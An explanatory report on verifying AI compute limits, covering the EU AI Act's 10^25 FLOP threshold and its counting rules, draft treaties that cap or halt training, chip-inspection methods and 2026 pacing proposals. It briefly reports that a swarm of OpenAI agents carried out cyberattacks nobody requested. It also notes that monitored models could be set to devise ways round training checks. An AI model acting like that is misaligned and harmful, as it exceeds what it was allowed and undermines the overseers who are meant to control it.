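The European Union's AI Act already attaches duties to the amount of compute used to train a model. Under the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is well above that threshold.

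The Act lets developers train models with any amount of compute, but above 10^25 FLOP they have to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, which a cap on training would have to include.

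### What a developer has to report

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply the threshold. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Training on this scale takes a lot of planning, so the Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run begins. A developer whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking the model's compute, even after release, because later training could raise the total above the threshold.

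The notification should give the estimated total compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer arrived at it. It does not have to include any code, data or weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended also asking for the number and type of chips, their expected utilization, the length of the training and the basic architecture. With these, officials could recalculate the total instead of taking it on trust.

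A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeds the threshold. The Commission strongly advises such developers to send any details relevant to the model's abilities, such as its architecture, parameter count, training techniques and data selection. Claiming an exception can therefore reveal much more about a model than the notification does.

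### What counts toward the total

Developers may calculate compute from the model or from the hardware used, and they must count all operations equally, whatever the number format. As a general rule, the European Commission wants them to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how its guidelines treat the main cases. Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, and a reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

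| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer then discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
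| Training a reward model | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |
| Experiments that only taught the engineers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on synthetic data makes clear that generating answers during reinforcement learning counts as training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100.

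Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

Erben and colleagues would count self-play like this because the moves depend on the model's current state. They would leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse, partly because an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote a text or how much compute generating it took. The Commission includes such data unless it is public, so an inspector has to know where a dataset came from but may not need to read it. If a developer says a dataset is public, the inspector can compare its hash with that of the public copy. For private data, the inspector needs the size of the model that generated it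 and the number of tokens generated, including those the developer discarded.

The last row of the table means that the threshold counts model FLOP, not hardware FLOP. Converting a chip meter's readings to model FLOP would require some knowledge of the training software.

### When two runs make one model

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so compute from later training counts toward the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Six months later, it trains the same model on another 3 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither run reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the model's total is 1.17 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

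An inspector with perfect records of both runs could still conclude that no model had passed 10^25 FLOP if they did not know that the second run started from the weights the first one produced. Matching hashes of the two sets of weights would prove the connection, but a developer who wanted to hide it could change the weights slightly between runs. The inspector would therefore need every run to have a documented starting point, as in Shavit's plan.

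If another company does the second run instead, the Commission normally holds that company responsible for the modified model only if it used more than a third of the original training compute, which is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. A company that added 2.7 × 10^24 would usually have no duties, and nobody would have to report the total of 1.17 × 10^25. If it trained on 4 trillion tokens instead, it would add 3.6 × 10^24 and become responsible for the modified model. It would then presumably have to notify the Commission, because the total includes the compute used to train the existing weights.

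Sometimes the second company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 if it is not. (The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all.)

The one-third rule spares companies that make small changes to other people's models. It would create a loophole in a compute cap, because a model could pass through several companies that each added slightly less than a third. The rule does not cover companies acting on the original developer's behalf, but an inspector would have to know who controlled each run to enforce that exception.

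### How much error the Commission allows

The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. Developers must also document their assumptions. The margin is realistic, since the first two counts for Llama 3.1 405B differed by almost a fifth.

Still, a 30% margin of error leaves considerable uncertainty about which models exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model truly used 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly estimate 9.0 × 10^24, just within the permitted error, and would have no reason to notify anyone. Only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP rules out a true total above the threshold.

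A reporting threshold can tolerate error in a developer's compute estimate because the Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class on other grounds, such as its capabilities. Under a cap, the same error would determine whether a run was legal. A cap could instead apply to the upper end of the developer's margin of error, which would give developers a reason to measure more precisely.

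### Checking the declared total

The Commission cannot tell from a notification whether the number in it is true. Erben and colleagues reviewed ways to check declared totals and to find models that developers never declared.

| Method | Evidence it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two or more estimates of the total | Chip-hours, utilization, parameters, tokens and perhaps energy use | All the figures may come from the same developer |
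| Ask cloud companies | Type and amount of work each customer did | Most data centers are outside the EU |
| Identify large cloud customers | Ownership, purpose and access to chips | Needs foreign cooperation |
| Map large computing clusters | Public statements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use | Can be intrusive |
| Infer compute from test results | The model's scores on standard tests | Efficient training also raises scores |
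| Protect whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Depends on somebody coming forward |
| Record activity on the chips | Logs, inspections and a register of chips | The technology is not ready |

The first two methods are for declared totals, and the next two are for undeclared runs. The last three can help with both.

Comparing estimates is the easiest method to introduce, since the Commission can already request the necessary information. For 23 models with enough published data, the machine-side and model-side counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect careful fraud. A developer who halved both its reported chip-hours and tokens would pass. An energy figure would help more if it came from the electricity supplier.

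They prefer the machine-side count for regulation because developers usually regard chip use as less sensitive than a model's architecture or the size of its dataset, and because other companies can help confirm it. They also think regulators should accept cluster-wide averages. With 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a separate log from each chip would be unwieldy. However, chip records cannot easily separate work that counts toward the threshold from work that doesn't, especially when both run on the same chip.

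Cloud companies' records would provide an independent check on developers, but around three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, and EU officials may not be able to compel foreign companies to hand over records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily request the records as proof of compliance.

To find undeclared runs, officials could begin with companies known to have enough chips. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. The study recommends satellite images and other forms of unilateral monitoring only as a last resort, for companies that officials suspect of persistent fraud.

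Test results are attractive because officials can obtain them without learning anything about the training. Models trained with more compute score higher on average, so a score that is unusually high for the declared compute could prompt an investigation. It could not prove the declaration false, because better data or training methods might explain the score.

The study recommends three modest immediate steps: requiring both kinds of estimate, investigating models that perform suspiciously well, and protecting whistleblowers. It concludes that comprehensive verification would probably require new laws or international agreements.

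### The threshold as a first filter

Even an accurate total may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI made this case in a 2025 article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. (Google DeepMind develops large models, so it has a stake in the rules.)

The article's main example is distillation. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities but took only 3% as much compute to train. If the count leaves out the teacher's compute, the student looks far less capable than it is. A similar problem can arise when a law ignores the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pre-training budget, although Epoch AI describes this as an extreme case. The EU includes much of this compute, but the 2023 US executive order did not.

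Some uses of compute also improve a model more than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to work on each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figures.

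Epoch AI still considers thresholds useful for identifying which models deserve a closer look, even if total compute does not show exactly what those models can do. Developers roughly know their compute before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to be those trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues likewise see the threshold as a way to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can still add it to the systemic-risk class.

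This defense works only if the filter stays selective. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would include too many older models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens more models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

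A compute cap would miss small but capable models unless it included a second route for catching them. Distillation would also weaken a cap that used the EU's counting rules. A developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a teacher model and the same amount to train a student. Neither model would exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP, although 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP had gone into the student's abilities. If the developer merged the two sets of weights instead, the Commission's rules would add the two totals. A cap that counted teachers' compute would require inspectors to know which models had taught which, as well as which weights came from which run.

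### What the Act asks for beyond the total

Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it to officials on request. Much of this documentation has little to do with the threshold.

| Information | Main purpose | Use in checking the total |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Helps officials and companies that build on the model understand it | The parameter count is half of the model-side formula |
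| Training methods and design choices | Helps officials judge capabilities and risks | Shows which stages of training to count |
| Type, origin and selection of the data | Helps with copyright and with finding bias | The number of tokens is the other half of the formula |
| Compute and training time | Shows the scale of the training | Gives the total and supports the machine-side count |
| Energy consumption | Shows the environmental cost | Allows a separate rough estimate |
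| Results of tests | Shows what the model can do and where it fails | May reveal a suspiciously low total |

An inspector checking only the total compute would need the parameter count and the number of tokens, but not the full architecture or the text. A token count does not show whose work the tokens came from, so the Act requires a public summary of the training content and a policy for complying with copyright law. Energy figures may be slow to become useful, since LexisNexis lists energy reporting among the subjects the Commission gave lower priority in 2026.

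Developers of open-source models do not have to keep most of this documentation unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. They must still publish the summary of training content, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

### What officials may demand

Article 78 allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers under the Act, and requires them to delete the data once they no longer need them. The European Commission has also committed to protecting trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains while supervising developers.

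How much this limit restricts officials depends on which power they are using. To decide whether a model passed 10^25 FLOP, they need the total, the figures behind it and the links between runs, but they would struggle to justify asking for the training data. The Commission also has to check developers' risk assessments, cybersecurity and copyright policies, and some of these checks may require details that would be excessive for counting operations. The same wording would restrict inspectors much more in a law that contained only a compute cap.

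The Commission has broad powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can request access to the model, including its source code, for these evaluations. Article 93 lets it require safety measures or order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

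Baker and colleagues propose a similar sequence, but EU officials could examine the model directly rather than through a sealed system. The Commission warns that companies may face more requests for information and access unless they sign an approved code of practice and report regularly on how they follow it, because it would otherwise know less about how they comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

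The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

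Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler adds that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, one of the measures that Erben and colleagues recommended.

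On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that officials could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission may find it harder to check many models closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

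## Draft agreements that cap training or halt it

The EU lets developers exceed its threshold if they accept extra duties, but researchers have drafted international agreements that would make training above a threshold illegal. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The proposed thresholds differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one that reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and bans all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another reserves training above 10^24 FLOP for a multinational consortium.

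Two designs describe inspection in more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the articles of a treaty. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The scenario's verification plan would first allow only inference on monitored chips and permit verified training later.

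### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

| Type of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, and approved methods only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Many models already in use would be over the limit. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the draft allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many of the weights are public and nobody can recall them. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

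The draft requires operators to count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to an 8-bit format doesn't lower the total counted toward the cap.

It is less clear on related runs. The articles apply each limit to a single run and, unlike the European Commission's guidelines, have no rule for adding up successive runs. An operator could propose ten further training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, each under the limit. Each run would need the inspectors' approval, so they could refuse once they noticed the pattern, but only if they knew that the runs shared a model. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and a hundred of them could add up to almost 10^24 FLOP.

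### What inspectors may see under each clause

Developers would have to disclose much more than a FLOP count. Before any run in the monitored band, the operator would report all its training code, all its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. A French company training a mid-sized model would have to show its code to inspectors from two foreign governments.

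| What inspectors get | Rule it mainly serves | Does the limit on operations need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters, with locations, types, serial numbers and network links | Limit on operations | Yes |
| Notice of chip transfers and supervision of chip destruction | Completeness of the register | Yes |
| Continuing physical access to the chips | Limit on operations | Yes, until better devices exist |
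| Estimate of total FLOP | Limit on operations | Yes |
| All training code | Approved methods only | Only to confirm the count, which a sealed system could do |
| All training data | Review of the planned run | Only its size and origin |
| Saved copies of the model, including the final one | Watching for dangerous abilities | No, though hashes of them would help link runs |
| Interviews with researchers | Ban on certain AI research | No, though an interview might reveal a hidden site |

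Most of the secrets are in the code, the data and the saved models, and inspectors would hardly need to see any of these under a plain cap. But they have to read the code under the draft because it allows only methods on an approved list, and nobody can recognize a new training technique from a count of operations.

Scher and colleagues justify regulating methods by citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would reach the ability that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. Inspectors would have to lower the cap every year to hold AI at the same level, and each cut would roughly triple the number of chips they had to sample. The code access therefore supports the cap in the long run by restraining research rather than by checking any particular run.

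The draft requires inspectors to examine the data under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and bars them from taking data or storage devices out of the building. Review can also go through "secure mechanisms" that the treaty's technical body approves, which might include a sealed room like Cankaya's. A looser clause on saved models requires the operator to give the technical body copies on request and leaves the details of monitoring to a future annex. If those copies left the site, the rule against removing data would protect much less than it appears to.

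### Gathering the chips

Every group of chips with more than the computing power or memory of 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Countries would have 120 days to move them there and would update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

The draft's size limit leaves small groups of chips unmonitored, so inspectors have many fewer questions to answer. This exemption is fairly safe for the 10^24 FLOP limit, because 16 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would need about five years to reach it. It is doubtful for the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training, which the same chips could pass in about six months, or three months in an 8-bit format.

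An operator might also link many small groups. The draft counts chips as one group if they share a site, have fast connections or work together on a job, and it limits memory as well as speed to make distributed training harder. An inspector who finds sixteen chips in a university basement would still need evidence, such as sales records or the amount of data passing through the building's internet connection, that they aren't part of a larger group.

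### What inspection teams could do at once

Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's first author, earlier wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with Lisa Thiergart. They discuss how soon anyone could use each inspection method, and they assume the cheater is a well-funded government.

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They would visit data centers, compare the chips with the operator's list and install cameras to check that none leave. They would need a lot of access to buildings but very little information, since a camera pointed at a door records nothing about a model. Like chip counting, interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology.

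Chips that report their own location would spare operators visits from inspectors. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else, so this method probably can't be used until tamper-resistant chips are available.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network speed an especially promising way to find out what the chips are doing. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The group can still answer users' questions, because text is small. But training a large model across many groups requires exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. Over an outside link carrying 10 megabytes a second, one full set of 16-bit updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B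 would take more than 22 hours to send. Operators could compress the updates and send them less often, and research on distributed training keeps making this easier.

Such a limit needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They would need physical access and continued monitoring, because a single undisclosed cable could defeat the limit.

Scher and Thiergart expect most of the other methods to take years of work, but they think engineers could design and test an add-on security processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They doubt that inspectors could identify training from power readings if a government were trying to disguise it, though temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors correctly labeled examples. The sensor experiments of 2026 are more encouraging, but it remains unclear whether sensors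 would work against the hardest disguises or at the largest sites.

They argue that intrusive access can often replace missing technology. That makes it harder to follow a rule that inspectors learn no more than necessary. Inspectors who had to enforce a treaty soon would rely on people on site, because the devices that would let them learn less would arrive later.

### Plan A and the approved list of models

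Plan A also begins by gathering chips. Auditors from each side would watch the other's declared sites and check the monitoring equipment for tampering. Other auditors in the chip factories would make sure that new chips went to those sites. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were where American auditors could monitor them. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

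The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s, 15,000 would be unmonitored. At 40% utilization, they could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. A gap that size might be tolerable in a deal that aims to keep any secret project far behind the open ones, but it is far too large for a strict global ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

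At first, the monitored chips could run only models on an approved list. The plan combines several enforcement methods that differ greatly in what they reveal.

Removing the fast network between racks of servers and limiting the speed of the remaining network would hinder training without revealing what the chips were computing. Erasing the chips' memory at intervals would destroy any partly trained model. The operator could then reload only approved weights, and inspectors would need to check the hash of the reloaded data. Neither measure would require a person or a machine to read users' prompts.

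Recording the network traffic and repeating a sample of the work, as in Cankaya's design, exposes far more information. In the plan's basic version, only the inspecting side has to trust the computer that repeats the work, so the operator has less protection against leaks. This access helps enforce the rule about approved models, which a plain cap doesn't include.

AI 2040 calls for total transparency in AI research and development, so that every country can see what is happening and enforce safeguards. Developers would publish their architectures and training methods, while data centers that serve customers would stay private. Plan A would make public some of the information that the MIRI draft tries to keep confidential. Publication would let outside scientists study the methods and help lagging companies catch up, but inspectors don't need the published information to count FLOP. A government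 that wanted only a cap could drop the publication requirement, although inspectors would lose an easy source of clues about undeclared work.

### Whether a halt needs fewer facts than a cap

A halt on training looks much easier to check than a cap. If all training is illegal, inspectors only need to prove that a training run took place. They don't need to know how long it lasted, how busy the chips were, which number format the chips used, or whether an earlier run produced the starting weights. Under a cap, compliance can depend on all of these.

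How much simpler inspection gets depends on what the chips may still do. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. That conclusion fits Scher and Thiergart's estimates. An inspector of a closed data center needs to know where the chips are and whether they have power, but needs to know more if inference is allowed.

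| Fact | All chips off | Inference only | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Whether they are running | Needed | Helpful | Helpful |
| Whether they are training a model | Not needed | Needed | Needed if capacity is above the cap |
| How many operations the training took | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, at least as an upper bound |
| Which runs contributed to a model | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
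| Whether the model in use is an approved one | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

A plain cap doesn't require the fact in the last row. Under an inference-only rule, operators must show that the models they run existed before the halt or have since been approved, because otherwise they could immediately deploy a model trained in secret. A list of hashes from the first day would identify the permitted weights, but checking that a chip is running those weights takes either a proof or a device that can read them. An inference-only rule can therefore require deeper inspection by machines than a high cap on training, which inspectors may be able to verify from chip-hours alone.

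A halt also leaves less room for error than a cap. Suppose monitoring misses 1% of the work done by an operator with 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, that 1% could amount to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If the operator had declared 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be well under a cap of 10^26 even if all the missing work was training. Under a halt, the same gap could conceal a model trained with twelve times the compute the MIRI draft allows. Inspectors would need fewer kinds of facts under a halt, but those facts would have to cover almost every chip and hour.

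Another difficulty is that a literal halt would ban small runs, such as the slight adjustments companies often make to a model for one customer. If the parties exempted small adjustments, they would need a number to define "small" and would again have to count compute. Scher and colleagues describe the MIRI draft as a halt, but it already works through numerical limits, and they set the lowest one high enough that hobbyists wouldn't break it by accident.

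Caps and halts both depend on finding the chips. Lifland (2026), a co-author of Plan A, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule requiring approval before each training run needs verified records of how a company uses its compute, because the obvious way to cheat is to train on chips that nobody is watching. A halt simplifies what inspectors must check on each known chip, but it doesn't help them find unknown ones.

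### Starting with inference

The practical case for starting with inference-only checks is that they might be ready sooner and would let companies keep earning money from existing models. It would be very hard to win support for an agreement that turned off every chatbot. *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training* also offers a guess that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that got around the strongest of the checks described earlier, unless AI sped up the research. If the checks took a year to install, governments would have two years in total to develop something better.

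The exception in that guess may be important, because monitored chips would still be running powerful models and an operator could ask those models to work on this problem. An inspector who confirmed only that every reply came from an approved model would not notice this.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into this approach. She writes that interest in it seems to be growing among people who work on verification, and names Plan A as an explicit example. She doesn't call inference-only checks useless or argue for going straight to training verification. Checks on training are arguably harder to build, but they would allow some training to continue.

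That difference would matter most when a halt was due to end. Suppose the parties wanted to permit a single run of 10^23 FLOP to test a safety method. Equipment that only detects training would show inspectors that the run had started, but not when it passed the limit. The parties would have to keep the ban or take the operator's word. Tools for counting and attributing training may need years of development, so someone has to fund them during the halt. Plan A does put verified training second, so the disagreement is mostly about how much effort to spend on it now.

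Checks on inference have their own weaknesses. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Commercial technology exists today for fifteen of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. The MIRI draft avoids some of these problems by stopping training early. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers had already trained a model whose use could cause catastrophic harm, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. The longer governments wait to halt training, the more inspectors might have to learn about how people use the models.

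### What governments have proposed

All of these drafts come from outside government. The official EU and US measures described earlier at most use compute to decide who has extra duties, and none limits how much compute anyone may use. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

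In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported creating an international AI organization modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, but that proposal sets no limit on training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Also in 2026, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures.

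Developers and campaigners disagree about whether a halt should follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30, 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

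## Pacing proposals of 2026 that cap research compute or capability

Amodei opposes a halt, but he has twice called on AI companies to slow down. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The usual word for this is now "pacing". Most pacing proposals limit things like the share of a company's chips that do research, how soon a new model may help to build the next one, or how capable a model may become, rather than the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors cannot tell from a FLOP total alone whether a company is following such a rule.

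### What Amodei's essays would have inspectors check

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. His first step is for every leading company to host outside evaluators with roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

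He calls the evaluators the key step in verifying any pacing commitment. They would have content-level access from the start, not only when the counts look suspicious, because nobody can assess a training process from totals.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. It would also pace the frontier by blocking companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). To enforce such a threshold, an inspector needs test results for every model, including unreleased ones, and has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

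Anthropic has begun a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

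An inspector needs the same facts whatever the length of the wait. These include when training ended, whether the model advances the frontier, which model ran each internal job during the wait, and what each job was for. Lifland adds that auditors would have to separate internal from external use and make sure research done through the public version was not getting back to the company. They would also have to account for all the company's chips.

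Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This looks easier to check, because electrical sensors could detect a large training run. But reinforcement learning and smaller runs would set off the same sensors, and the company has not promised to stop those. An inspector would also need to see the company's internal schedule to confirm that the run would otherwise have started in November.

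### A log of everything the chips do

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, would limit research compute, for example by letting a company use only 10% of its compute for AI research and development. Lifland prefers this to delaying training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods during a delay. The next approved run could then apply all of those methods at once, or a rival could steal them in the meantime.

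The project proposes enforcing such limits through "verified compute allocation disclosures", regular reports on what a company's chips were doing, checked by outside auditors. The auditors would still have to search for undeclared chips, but they would also have to confirm what the known chips did, which takes more information than a compute cap requires.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database in which a company would record every job on its chips. The fields in each entry would depend on whether the job is research, inference for customers, inference for employees, or monitoring, which here means using AI to watch other AI for misuse or other problems.

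| Field | What the company records | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, chip type and time | How much computing the job used, and when | Quantity |
| User | The job's owner, or the key a customer or employee logged in with | Quantity, but it identifies people |
| Model | Which model did the inference or monitoring | Quantity |
| Tokens | How much text the model processed | Quantity |
| Use in training | Whether text from inference later feeds into training | Quantity |
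| Links to other jobs | Which job or AI agent started which, and what each monitor watches | Quantity |
| Code and datasets | What a research job ran, and on what data | Content |
| Transcripts | Prompts and replies, except where the company has agreed not to keep them | Content |

An inspector checking a cap on training would want most of the quantity-level fields anyway, especially the links between jobs, which could show that two runs contributed to one model. The code, datasets and transcripts are there to establish what each job was for.

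Once the log is complete, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. It then sorts the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand, and estimates how much compute sat idle. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering data, and running any internal inference that helps with these. A project that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work.

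### Why chip-hours cannot identify research

Suppose two teams each use 1,000 H100s for a week to fine-tune the same model. One wants to make it better at writing software, and the other wants to find out whether training can stop it from deceiving users. Both projects could use the same number of chip-hours and operations and draw the same power. An auditor would have to look at the code and data to tell them apart.

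Inference raises the same difficulty. An employee may ask a model to write a program that trains its successor, while a customer asks the same model for a payroll program of the same length. The customer's request could also be AI research for another company. The account name helps separate employees from customers, but only the transcript shows what the model was asked to write.

Even if inspectors read everything, some cases would be hard to classify. For example, a better method of understanding what happens inside a model may also help engineers make it more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define the boundary crisply, but they think its exact location matters little, provided that no company can make large capability gains with compute labeled as non-capabilities work. Applying that condition also requires judging what research might lead to.

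A sealed system could do some of the sorting and report a category without showing anyone the code. But while a rerun calculation has a correct answer to match, two honest classifiers can disagree about whether a project counts as capabilities research. Someone would then have to read the code or accept an arbitrary ruling.

A rule could avoid the question by limiting all compute that does not serve customers. Auditors would then need to establish only that the customers were real and that the work done for them was not used in research. But the rule would also limit safety research, which pacing is supposed to give people time to do.

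### How much error an audit might leave

The public would see much less than the auditors. Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks that gives the share of compute in each category, the methods used, the likely errors and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. In their invented example, a company that isn't pacing spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 2% on customers' work that later feeds into training, and 19% on serving other customers. A company that is pacing spends 20% on capabilities research and 51% on serving customers.

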